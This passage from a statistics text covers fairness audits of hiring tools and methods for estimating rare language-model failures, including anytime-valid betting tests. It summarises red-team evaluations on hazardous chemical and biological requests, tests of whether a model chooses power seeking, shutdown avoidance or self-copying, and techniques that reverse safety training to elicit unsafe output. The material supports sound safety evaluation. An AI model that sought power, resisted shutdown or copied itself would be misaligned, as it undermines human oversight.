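| 11 | 1.26% | 0.5% | 0.71% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 4.69% | 0.5% | 0.83% | 2.5% |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag all five groups at the 5% level. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, the auditor would flag two. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false rejection, at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

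Sture Holm's method, published in 1979, gives the same guarantee and flags three groups. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, then 5%/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Holm's method flags every group that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so an auditor who wants to control the family-wise error rate has little reason beyond simplicity to prefer Bonferroni.

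The Benjamini–Hochberg method flags four groups. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with thresholds that rise in equal steps of 0.5%. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, to 5%. The standard proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. An audit of Hispanic women, all women and all Hispanic applicants counts some people more than once, so the auditor should check that assumption before relying on the 5% limit.

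All three methods reduce false alarms but miss more real disparities. With ten equally treated groups of 100, uncorrected tests flag at least one group 38% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction lowers this to 2%. It also lowers the chance of detecting a group with a true selection rate of 14%, from 46% to 9%. In groups of 25, a corrected test flags a group only if the tool selects nobody from it. That happens 2% of the time when the true rate is 14%, and 28% of the time when it is 5%, a quarter of the reference rate. An employer with small groups could therefore apply an accepted correction, find no significant disparities, and report that result as if it were evidence of fairness.

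### Proving that every group is treated acceptably

Reversing the null hypothesis changes what the auditor has to correct for. Suppose the employer must show that every group's selection rate is above the 16% benchmark. The null hypothesis is then that at least one group's rate is 16% or lower. The auditor tests each group at the 5% level, and the tool passes only if the auditor can reject a rate of 16% or lower for every group.

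Roger Berger proved in 1982 that such a procedure needs no correction for multiple testing. He was writing about acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects goods that must meet several standards at once. If a hiring tool is unacceptable, at least one group has a rate at or below the benchmark. The tool can pass only if that group passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding more tests can only make an overall pass harder, so the chance of a false pass stays at or below 5% however many groups there are and however they overlap. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test.

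This standard would wrongly fail a very large number of tools. In a group of 25, the tool must select at least 8 people, or 32%, to show at the 5% significance level that the true selection rate is above 16%. If the true rate is 20%, this happens only 11% of the time, and the chance that it happens in all ten such groups is about 1 in 4 billion. For a tool that treats all ten groups equally to pass 80% of the time, each group would need about 1,240 applicants. If only one group were tested, it would still need about 550. Few employers have that many applicants in every category, so a city that adopted this standard would have to accept pooled data, a more lenient benchmark or many unresolved cases.

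Berger's result covers only the claim that every group is acceptable. Suppose a vendor tests ten groups, all exactly at the benchmark, and advertises each one that passes. With 25 people in each group, at least one group falsely passes 31% of the time, so the vendor needs to correct for multiple testing.

### The dispute over adjustment

Some researchers object to correcting for multiple comparisons even when the null hypothesis is that no disparity exists. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that correcting means treating chance as the default explanation for everything in the data. He thought scientists should follow up possible leads rather than miss more real effects to avoid some false ones. Thomas Perneger added in 1998 that corrections make the meaning of one comparison depend on how many others a researcher happened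 to make.

That objection has some force in hiring. A Black woman who wants to know whether a tool treats Black women fairly has no obvious reason to care how many other groups the auditor examined. An employer could also exploit the correction by adding groups that nobody suspects are disadvantaged, which would raise the amount of evidence needed to show bias against Black women.

The case for correcting for multiple tests is strongest when readers look at many results and react to the worst. Without a correction, they would find something alarming in most audits of fair tools, and reporting how many groups the auditor tested would help only readers who know how to adjust for it. Ralf Bender and Stefan Lange argued, in replies to Perneger and in later work, that researchers need corrections when they combine several tests into one confirmatory conclusion, but can omit them in openly exploratory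 studies.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a flag. If a flag only leads the auditor to collect more data on that group, a strict correction seems unwise, because a missed disparity may last until the next year's audit. If a regulator would fine the employer based on the worst of 20 comparisons, controlling the family-wise error rate is only fair to the employer. Rothman's position also depends on researchers reporting every comparison they made, so it does not apply to an auditor who tries several selection thresholds and publishes only the most flattering result.

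### Borrowing information from other groups

Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in 1991 that both sides had overlooked the better option of adjusting the estimates themselves. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true selection rates vary around a common average and estimates each group's rate partly from its own applicants and partly from those in the other groups. The smaller the group, the more its estimate moves towards the average.

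Suppose past audits suggest that true rates average 20% and typically differ from that by about 4 percentage points. In a common version of the model, this prior information is worth 99 applicants, and a group with x selections among n applicants has an estimated rate of

(x + 99 × 0.20)/(n + 99).

If the tool selects 2 of 25 applicants, the raw rate is 8% and the estimate is 17.6%, above the four-fifths benchmark. If it selects 40 of 500, the raw rate is still 8%, but the estimate is 10% because the larger group provides much more information. Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that models like this usually make separate corrections unnecessary, since they move the extreme estimates that would otherwise cause false alarms toward the average.

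But a group with an unusually low true selection rate looks much like one that was unlucky. In the example, the model's estimate for a group of 25 falls below 16% only if the tool selects nobody. An equally treated group therefore has a 0.4% chance of being flagged, compared with 23% under the raw four-fifths rule. If the group's true rate is 8%, though, the chance of flagging it also falls, from 86% to 12%. Using the model amounts to assuming that so large a disparity is very unlikely, and an audit for discrimination should leave that question open.

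An auditor can reduce this risk by using a model that allows for occasional extreme groups and publishing the raw counts beside the adjusted rates. The auditor can also report the probability that a group's true rate is below the benchmark, alongside the best estimate. For a group of 25, that probability will often be far from both 0 and 1, and saying so would be more honest than calling the group fair.

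### Auditing very many subgroups

Combining sex with race or ethnicity gives 23 groups, but adding age, disability and type of job would soon produce thousands of overlapping ones. A Bonferroni correction ignores the overlap and can be far too strict. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), by John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, offers an alternative based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

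In each resample, the auditor recalculates every group's disparity, adjusts the errors for group size, and records the largest. The auditor then uses the distribution of these largest errors to set margins wide enough for all the bounds to hold at once 95% of the time. Because overlapping groups share applicants, their errors are correlated, and the margins can be narrower than they would be for unrelated groups. Cherian and Candès extend the method to some infinite collections of groups, such as all groups defined by a range of ages and incomes.

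The auditor can use the bounds to flag a group if even the most favorable disparity compatible with the data is too large, or to certify it if even the least favorable one is small enough. Searching the data for the worst group doesn't invalidate the result as long as the auditor fixed the whole collection of groups beforehand. Very small groups will still usually get neither verdict because their bounds are wide, and four applicants are too few for the large-sample approximations the method relies on.

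### Auditing as applicants arrive

A yearly audit can leave a disparity undetected for months. An employer could instead use a sequential test, which updates the results with each new applicant and keeps the overall error rate below a set level despite the repeated checks. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study how to run such tests for many groups or uses of a system at once. Their null hypothesis is that the system works as intended in every stream of data. Each stream has a running measure of evidence against this hypothesis, which starts at 1 and tends to grow if the system isn't working as intended in that stream.

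For a single stream, the auditor raises an alarm at the 5% level when the evidence measure reaches 20. With ten streams, an auditor using the Bonferroni correction waits until one of the ten measures reaches 200. The auditor could instead raise an alarm when the average of the ten measures reaches 20. This is never slower, because one measure at 200 brings the average to 20 even if the rest are at zero.

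Multiplying the measures can raise an alarm much sooner when many streams have a problem. Ten streams with evidence of 1.35 each have a product of 20, although none would attract attention alone. Multiplying can do worse when only one stream has a problem. If one stream has reached 200 and the other nine have drifted down to 0.7 each, the product is about 8, which is too low to raise an alarm. Bharti and colleagues propose a test that balances the two approaches. When few streams have a problem, its expected waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the number of streams, as with Bonferroni. When many do, the waiting time falls roughly in proportion to the number of streams.

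These methods don't fit hiring perfectly. Bharti and colleagues assume that every stream produces one observation at each step, but a small group may go weeks without an applicant. Multiplying evidence also requires independent streams, so an auditor could not use it on overlapping groups such as "women" and "Hispanic women." An alarm from the average or the product doesn't identify the affected group, so the auditor still has to find it.

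Outside auditors also need money or access for each observation. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, consider an auditor who can query a system only a limited number of times. The regulator tolerates a gap between two groups' selection rates up to a set limit. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit gaps within that limit and gaps beyond it. The auditor stops when the evidence for either is strong enough or the queries run out.

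In their experiments on benchmark datasets, audits often reached no verdict on systems whose true gap was close to the tolerance, because such cases need much more data. In the hiring example, an auditor using a 5% test with 80% power needs about 200 applicants from a group to show that a true selection rate of 10% is below the 16% benchmark, but over 8,000 if the true rate is 15%. In the experiments, seeing the system's numerical scores as well as its decisions sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but it helped less near the tolerance.

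Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tested a different fairness standard, which requires that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being selected. Testing it took more data because only qualified people count. This standard may be more relevant to hiring, but Local Law 144 does not require it, and employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The study's stopping thresholds are rules of thumb with no exact guarantee on the error rate, so a regulator would need to check how often they pass a biased tool before relying on them.

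## Forecasting language-model failures too rare to observe

Marking each answer as a pass or a failure reveals little about very rare failures, but the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes are more informative. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before picking each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can work out how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never gave that answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such probabilities from at most 1,000 prompts to predict how a model would behave over tens of thousands.

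### The riskiest prompts

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the behavior of interest. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. When users send n prompts and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk.

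Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few prompts often account for most of the risk. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and each of the others has a probability of 1 in 10 million. That one prompt then contributes about 50 times as many expected failures as all the others combined. Risk can also be spread across many prompts. If all 100,000 had a probability of 1 in 20,000, at least one failure would be 99% likely, although no single prompt would look dangerous.

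### Extending a straight line

A large deployment will contain more extreme prompts than a small test, and the forecaster has to estimate how much more extreme. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, whose central theorem says that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

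ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with the elicitation probability p. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecaster fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in the deployment. The theorem doesn't determine which of the three distributions applies. The team argues for the Gumbel partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve as training grows, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

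Two of the ten points are enough for a small example. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts, and the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. These mark the top 1 in 1,000 and the top 1 in 100 prompts, respectively. Between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, the size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

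| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

An ordinary audit that samples one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding no failures. If the fitted line holds at larger scales, a deployment of 100,000 prompts has roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure, and its ten riskiest prompts account for about half of that risk.

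The forecast is sensitive to a few observations. Raising the tenth-highest elicitation probability to 10⁻⁵ would lower the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.3%, because the probabilities would then climb more slowly towards the top of the ranking.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological hazards. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. They divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast probability for the riskiest deployment prompt with the measured one. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

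The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 prompts to make a forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low in 72% of cases, which is a serious fault in a safety forecast.

The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them missed by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could be small in absolute terms.

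To save computing, the team mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each hazard, which ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled many answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword, which is only a rough sign of a useful answer. In cases where no evaluation prompt had succeeded more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly predicted such a deployment prompt 75% of the time.

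In another experiment, this one without attackers, the team wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants, such as a legal or medical adviser, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the evaluation had made the bad choice the more likely one. The team cautions that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in open-ended work.

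All the deployments were simulations, at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. Forecasting failures over a billion prompts from an evaluation of 1,000 would require a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues think the method could work at that scale, since the line on a logarithmic plot would be only a little longer. That seems optimistic, because a slight bend in the line is hard to see over two or three orders of magnitude but could matter a great deal over six. The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and the team did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when that happens.

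### Sampling from a worse model

To measure a small elicitation probability without relying on one fixed sentence, a tester can use importance sampling, a standard method for simulating rare events. The tester draws answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimated failure rate from k answers is

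(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the answers that are failures.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose the original model fails on a prompt in two ways, A with probability 2 in 100,000 and B with probability 8 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000 in total. The altered model produces A 5% of the time and B 20% of the time. Both are 2,500 times as common as before, so each failure has a weight of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. If the tester samples 1,000 answers from the altered model and sees the expected 250 failures, the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take over three million answers to be equally precise.

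Suppose another altered model produces A 25% of the time and B only once in 100,000 answers. The tester again sees about 250 failures in 1,000 answers, but usually they are all A, each with a weight of 0.00008. The estimate is then 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. About one run in 100 includes a single B, which has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The average estimate over all runs is still correct, but the estimate from almost every run is badly wrong.

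Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. For N answers, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the altered model's answers that fail, and χ² measures how far its mix of failures differs from the original's. The first altered model has the right mix, so χ² is zero. With the second, χ² is about 16,000 and the true standard error is about 800% of the failure rate. A tester who has seen only A would calculate a standard error of 5%, because nothing in the sample shows that B exists.

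### Three ways to build the altered model

Three papers from 2026 differ mainly in how they make failures more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer the model's internal activity toward unsafe answers while it writes. They blend the steered model with the original so that no answer becomes impossible. On 313 harmful questions, their estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers roughly matched direct estimates from 10,000. The comparison left out questions for which the direct samples contained no failure, so it could not check the estimates for the rarest failures.

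When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When 10,000 answers to each question were sampled at random, 74% of the questions had at least one harmful answer. Some of these may be errors by the AI judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of questions would have at least one flag even with a perfectly safe model. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, only 18% of questions had a flagged answer, which suggests that false flags were rarer than this, at least on its answers.

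Steering requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if it is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model's weights, guided by a score that tends to rise as the model gets closer to failing. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, the score could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A penalty keeps the retrained model close to the original and grows when a few answers start to dominate the weights.

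They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Such events are harmless, but their true probabilities are easy to calculate accurately, unlike those of realistic failures. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, including training. With only 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. But training each altered model had first taken 38,400 answers. Because of this training, the method needed about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling for one fairly common event, a set of three words appearing in order about once in 400 texts.

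Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with versions of a model from before and after safety training. They measure how the training changed the probability of each token, then reverse the change and keep going past the earlier version until failures are common. They use a scan that involves no scoring to help decide how far to go, then score 1,024 answers at that point.

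ALE's main estimate assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line as the alteration is undone, and does not use importance sampling. ALE gets the slope of the line by averaging how fast the probability of each failure in the sample changes with the alteration. In one case, where a model wrote code to compare secret passwords, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12%) failed. The safety-trained model was 5.5 steps away. If each step back divided the rate by 4, the safety-trained model's failure rate would be about 6 in 100,000. Dividing by 4.5 instead would roughly halve that estimate, so a small error in the slope matters.

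| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Reichherzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models | Five open models | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Qwen3-8B |
| Alteration | Steered internal activity | Retrained weights | Reversed safety training |
| Failures | Harmful, flattering or made-up answers | Chosen words, profanity | Insecure code |
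| Rarest rate with a usable check | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a billion | A few in 100,000 |
| Main result | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest events | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

The numbers in the last row are not comparable because the failures differ so much in rarity and complexity. The October paper does compare methods directly on short pieces of code, where each failure takes a single form. Importance sampling from a carefully chosen altered model was typically off by a factor of 1.19, and ALE's straight line by a factor of 1.36. Choosing that altered model took about four times as many scored answers.

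On longer programs, which can fail in several ways, importance sampling sometimes went wrong in the same way as in the example with A and B. In one task, the safety-trained model failed about 12 times in 100,000, but none of its failing programs appeared among the altered model's programs. The importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, while the straight line's estimate was 31% too high. In another task, a single rare failure with a large weight made the importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high. The straight line also gave large errors, including one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high.

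Making failures more common can even lead to a severe underestimate. When Reichherzer and colleagues pushed the alteration three steps further than usual, the typical importance-sampling error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. One step earlier, a single answer had provided 99.1% of that estimate, and the new sample did not include that answer.

One task, which tested whether a program could safely read an untrusted file, also had a scoring flaw. The benchmark marked programs as security failures when they read the file safely but mishandled an error message. Such programs accounted for all the failures in the direct counts for the task's two rarest targets, so even a perfect estimate for those targets would have measured the scoring flaw instead of unsafe file reading.

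### What takes the place of the missing trials

Importance sampling greatly reduces the uncertainty that comes from sampling a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from sampling prompts. Suppose an auditor draws 100 prompts at random and learns with certainty that the model fails on each less than once in a million answers. By the rule of three, the model could still fail every time on up to 3% of all prompts.

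Such differences between prompts are realistic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat inflated, but harmful answers did appear sooner when the team sampled directly from rewordings with high estimates.

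An auditor therefore needs extreme-value forecasts to cover untested prompts, and importance sampling or ALE to cover unseen answers. The forecasts assume the line stays straight and future prompts resemble past ones. Importance sampling assumes the altered model produces every important kind of failure, and ALE assumes its own line is straight. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using estimates from 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But if they split the rewordings at random, almost every question in the 70% had very similar questions in the 30%, which would have made the prediction much easier.

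These methods also produce best estimates, but an auditor needs an upper bound to decide whether to pass a system. One option is to pass it only if the estimate is below a third of the limit, since ALE was usually accurate to within a factor of three. But ALE missed by more than that on 4 of 41 targets, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 21%, even if the targets count as independent tests. Not every miss would be an underestimate, but 21% is far above the 5% risk of a false pass that an auditor might accept.

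High estimates are easier to check than low ones. If a method estimates that a model fails on some prompt once in 5,000 answers, the auditor can draw 15,000 answers from the original model and, if the estimate is right, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A very low estimate could mean that the model is safe or that the altered copy missed something, and telling the two apart by direct sampling would take too many answers. The methods are therefore more useful for finding problems, and for checking whether safety training made a known failure rarer, than for justifying a pass. Importance sampling and ALE also need access to the model's weights or full token probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely give to outside auditors.

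### Failures nobody has named

All of these methods require someone to define the failure first. Colombi and colleagues build on the rule of three to give a bound for a known list of failure kinds. They also prove that if the list is endless, no useful bound can depend on the number of trials alone. A kind of failure with a 1% rate has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials, but if there were a million such kinds, about 43 would not appear.

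In that case, though, the average trial would show 10,000 kinds of failure at once, and the auditor would notice. Colombi and colleagues therefore build a bound that depends on the average number of kinds seen per trial. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 trials and records 200 failures of various kinds, each in a different trial. At 95% confidence, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.07% on the rate of the most common kind not yet seen. The rule of three gives 0.03% for a single kind named in advance, so covering an unlimited list of kinds only slightly more than doubles the bound.

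The bound applies to each unseen kind of failure separately, and many rare kinds could still add up to a large risk. The Good–Turing estimate approximates their combined probability. If 50 kinds had appeared exactly once in the 10,000 trials, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next trial would be about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Both calculations assume that the scorer will recognize a new kind of failure and that new trials come from the same source as the old ones. Neither assumption is safe when users keep finding new uses for the model.

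Colombi and colleagues also propose a stopping rule: the auditor keeps testing until the bound falls below a chosen rate. Their theorems cover a number of trials fixed in advance, so they don't prove the paper's claim that the 95% guarantee still holds at that point by construction. Because the bound moves with the data, it could dip below the target early by chance. The rule did control the error in their simulations, but an auditor who wants a proven guarantee while using the results to decide when to stop needs a test designed for that purpose.

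## An audit that may stop at any time

Auditors often choose their next cases based on earlier results, write more prompts like the ones that failed, and stop when they feel sure. Guides for AI developers commonly recommend test suites of 10 to 50 cases built this way. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what an audit this flexible can prove. Their test is anytime-valid, which means its error rate stays below 5% whenever the auditor stops, even if the results prompted the decision to stop. Alpha spending, which vaccine monitors use, is less flexible because the timing of each look at the data must not depend on the results.

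### Betting against a claim

The method is called testing by betting. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each trial multiplies the stake by a factor that averages at most 1, so the auditor cannot expect to profit. A large profit is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a system's failure rate is at most 1%. At a rate of 1%, a fair ticket that pays 1 if the next trial fails costs 0.01. The auditor spends 20% of the stake on such tickets and keeps the rest. A success multiplies the stake by 0.8, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8 + 0.2 × 100, or 20.8. The average factor is 0.01 × 20.8 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 1 if the true rate is 1%, and below 1 if the true rate is lower.

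The auditor could stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the average stake at that point is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, which says that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that such a stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A twentyfold gain is therefore evidence at the 5% level whenever it occurs, and the auditor doesn't need to decide in advance how often to look.

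If the first trial fails, the stake jumps to 20.8 and the auditor rejects the claim at once. A system within the limit would be rejected this way at most 1% of the time. If the only failure comes on the second trial, the stake reaches 16.6, and the auditor needs another failure soon to reject the claim. For a system exactly at the limit, the stake reaches 20 in about 2% of audits. This error rate is below 5% partly because the stake often jumps well past 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyzes this kind of slack.

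The size of the bet determines which failure rates it can detect. With this bet, the stake grows in the long run only if the system fails more than about 7% of the time. If the system fails 5% of the time, which is five times the limit, the stake tends to shrink. A better bet for that system multiplies the stake by 5 after a failure and by 0.96 after a success, and the stake then typically reaches 20 within about 100 trials. The best factor for each result is its probability at the suspected failure rate divided by its probability at the limit. With those factors, the stake is the likelihood ratio in Wald's test.

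An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a running series of e-values that still yields an e-value if the tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop. The auditor's stake is an e-process, as is the evidence that Bharti and colleagues track for each stream in a multi-stream audit.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives as one advantage of e-values that a second team can continue where the first left off. If one auditor ends with a stake of 5 and another, encouraged by that result, runs new trials that multiply it by 4, the stake reaches 20 and the 5% guarantee still holds. Multiplying ordinary p-values gives no such guarantee, since the product of two independent p-values is 0.05 or less about 20% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. The stake has to carry over, however, because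 an auditor who loses it and starts again with a new stake of 1 gets another 5% chance of a false rejection.

### Betting that a system is safe

To pass a system, the auditor bets against the claim that its failure rate is at least 1%. The boldest bet puts the whole stake on success in every trial. Each success multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the stake reaches 20 after 299 trials without a failure, the same number as the rule of three requires. But a single failure reduces the stake to zero, and later successes cannot raise it again.

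A more cautious auditor stakes only part of the money on each trial. The table shows how many trials such an auditor needs to reach 20. The last row shows how many trials an ordinary test needs when the auditor decides beforehand how many failures to tolerate.

| Share staked on success | Factor after a failure | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
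| 100% | 0 | 299 | never | never |
| 90% | 0.1 | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 373 | 574 | 775 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Fixed plan | – | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Staking half nearly doubles the length of a clean audit, but each failure then adds only about 140 trials. The best share to stake depends on the true failure rate, and is 80% for a system that fails 1 time in 500 and 50% for one that fails 1 time in 200. An auditor who doesn't know the rate can adjust the share as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before its trial. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the trial counts are about a hundred times larger, and an auditor who stakes half needs about 59,900 clean trials.

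### The model's claim and the auditor's claim

Zhou and colleagues use this method to search for weak spots. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold (85% correct in the main experiment). Before each trial, the auditor picks a subgroup, then draws a case from it at random and scores the answer.

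The first null hypothesis, called the model's, is that no failure mode exists, which means that the system scores at least 85% in every eligible subgroup. Suppose the auditor suspects that it gets only 60% right in some subgroup. A wrong answer then multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the average factor is at most 1 whichever subgroup the auditor picks, so the auditor may follow any hunch about where to look next.

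The second null hypothesis, the auditor's, is that the search will succeed, meaning that within a budget of m trials the auditor will settle on failure modes and every subgroup chosen from then on will score below the threshold. The system passes the audit if the data reject this hypothesis. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so testing both requires no correction for multiple tests.

Passing a system takes more trials than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can have more than a 5% chance of passing a system before trial m, when the auditor's budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find something on the last trial. The bet on a pass therefore starts only after the budget is spent. Each correct answer from the system can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.85, so the 20-fold growth needed for a pass takes at least 19 further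 trials. With the budget of 40 used in the main experiments, the earliest possible pass comes after about 60 trials. If the system gets 95% of answers right in the subgroups the auditor chooses, a pass takes about 100 trials.

Both null hypotheses can also be false, because the system may have a failure mode that the auditor never finds. Passing the system then doesn't count as an error. A pass certifies the system only if the auditor is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups the auditor selects eventually all score below the threshold. The two null hypotheses then become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining experts' knowledge with learning algorithms that are known to converge on the worst cases.

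The theorem doesn't establish how large a budget is enough. At any finite budget, a pass strictly shows only that at least one subgroup chosen after the budget ran out met the threshold. Suppose an auditor catches an existing failure mode in 60% of audits and otherwise passes the system. An observer who starts with even odds that a failure mode exists should still give it a 29% probability after a pass, even if sound systems always pass. Developers could measure an auditor's success rate by planting known faults in test systems, much as Kaur recommends for red teams. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

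### What the experiments found

The main experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. The team simulated right and wrong answers rather than having a language model answer the questions. Simulated accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%. Accuracy in chemistry depended on the level of the question. In the three versions with a failure mode, it ranged from 25% to 40% in the worst, 50% to 75% in the second and 60% to 77% in the mildest. A fourth version, with chemistry accuracy of 92% to 96%, had no failure mode. Each audit could use up to 250 cases, and the team repeated each setting 100 times.

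The study compared an adaptive auditor with three auditors whose strategies were fixed in advance. The adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the next errors would be. Of the fixed auditors, one sampled evenly across subjects and levels, one learned where errors occurred from 30 extra cases and then stopped learning, and an "oracle" was given the failure mode from the start.

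The team also tried four ways of betting with the adaptive auditor. The auditor either assumed a fixed failure rate or updated its estimate after each answer. It also either started betting at the first trial or divided the stake among bets starting at different trials, so that losses during the early search didn't use up all the money. The auditor detected failure modes most often when it both updated its estimate and staggered its bets.

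The adaptive auditor substantially outperformed the two fixed auditors without access to the answer. These fixed auditors often passed faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those particular audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness.

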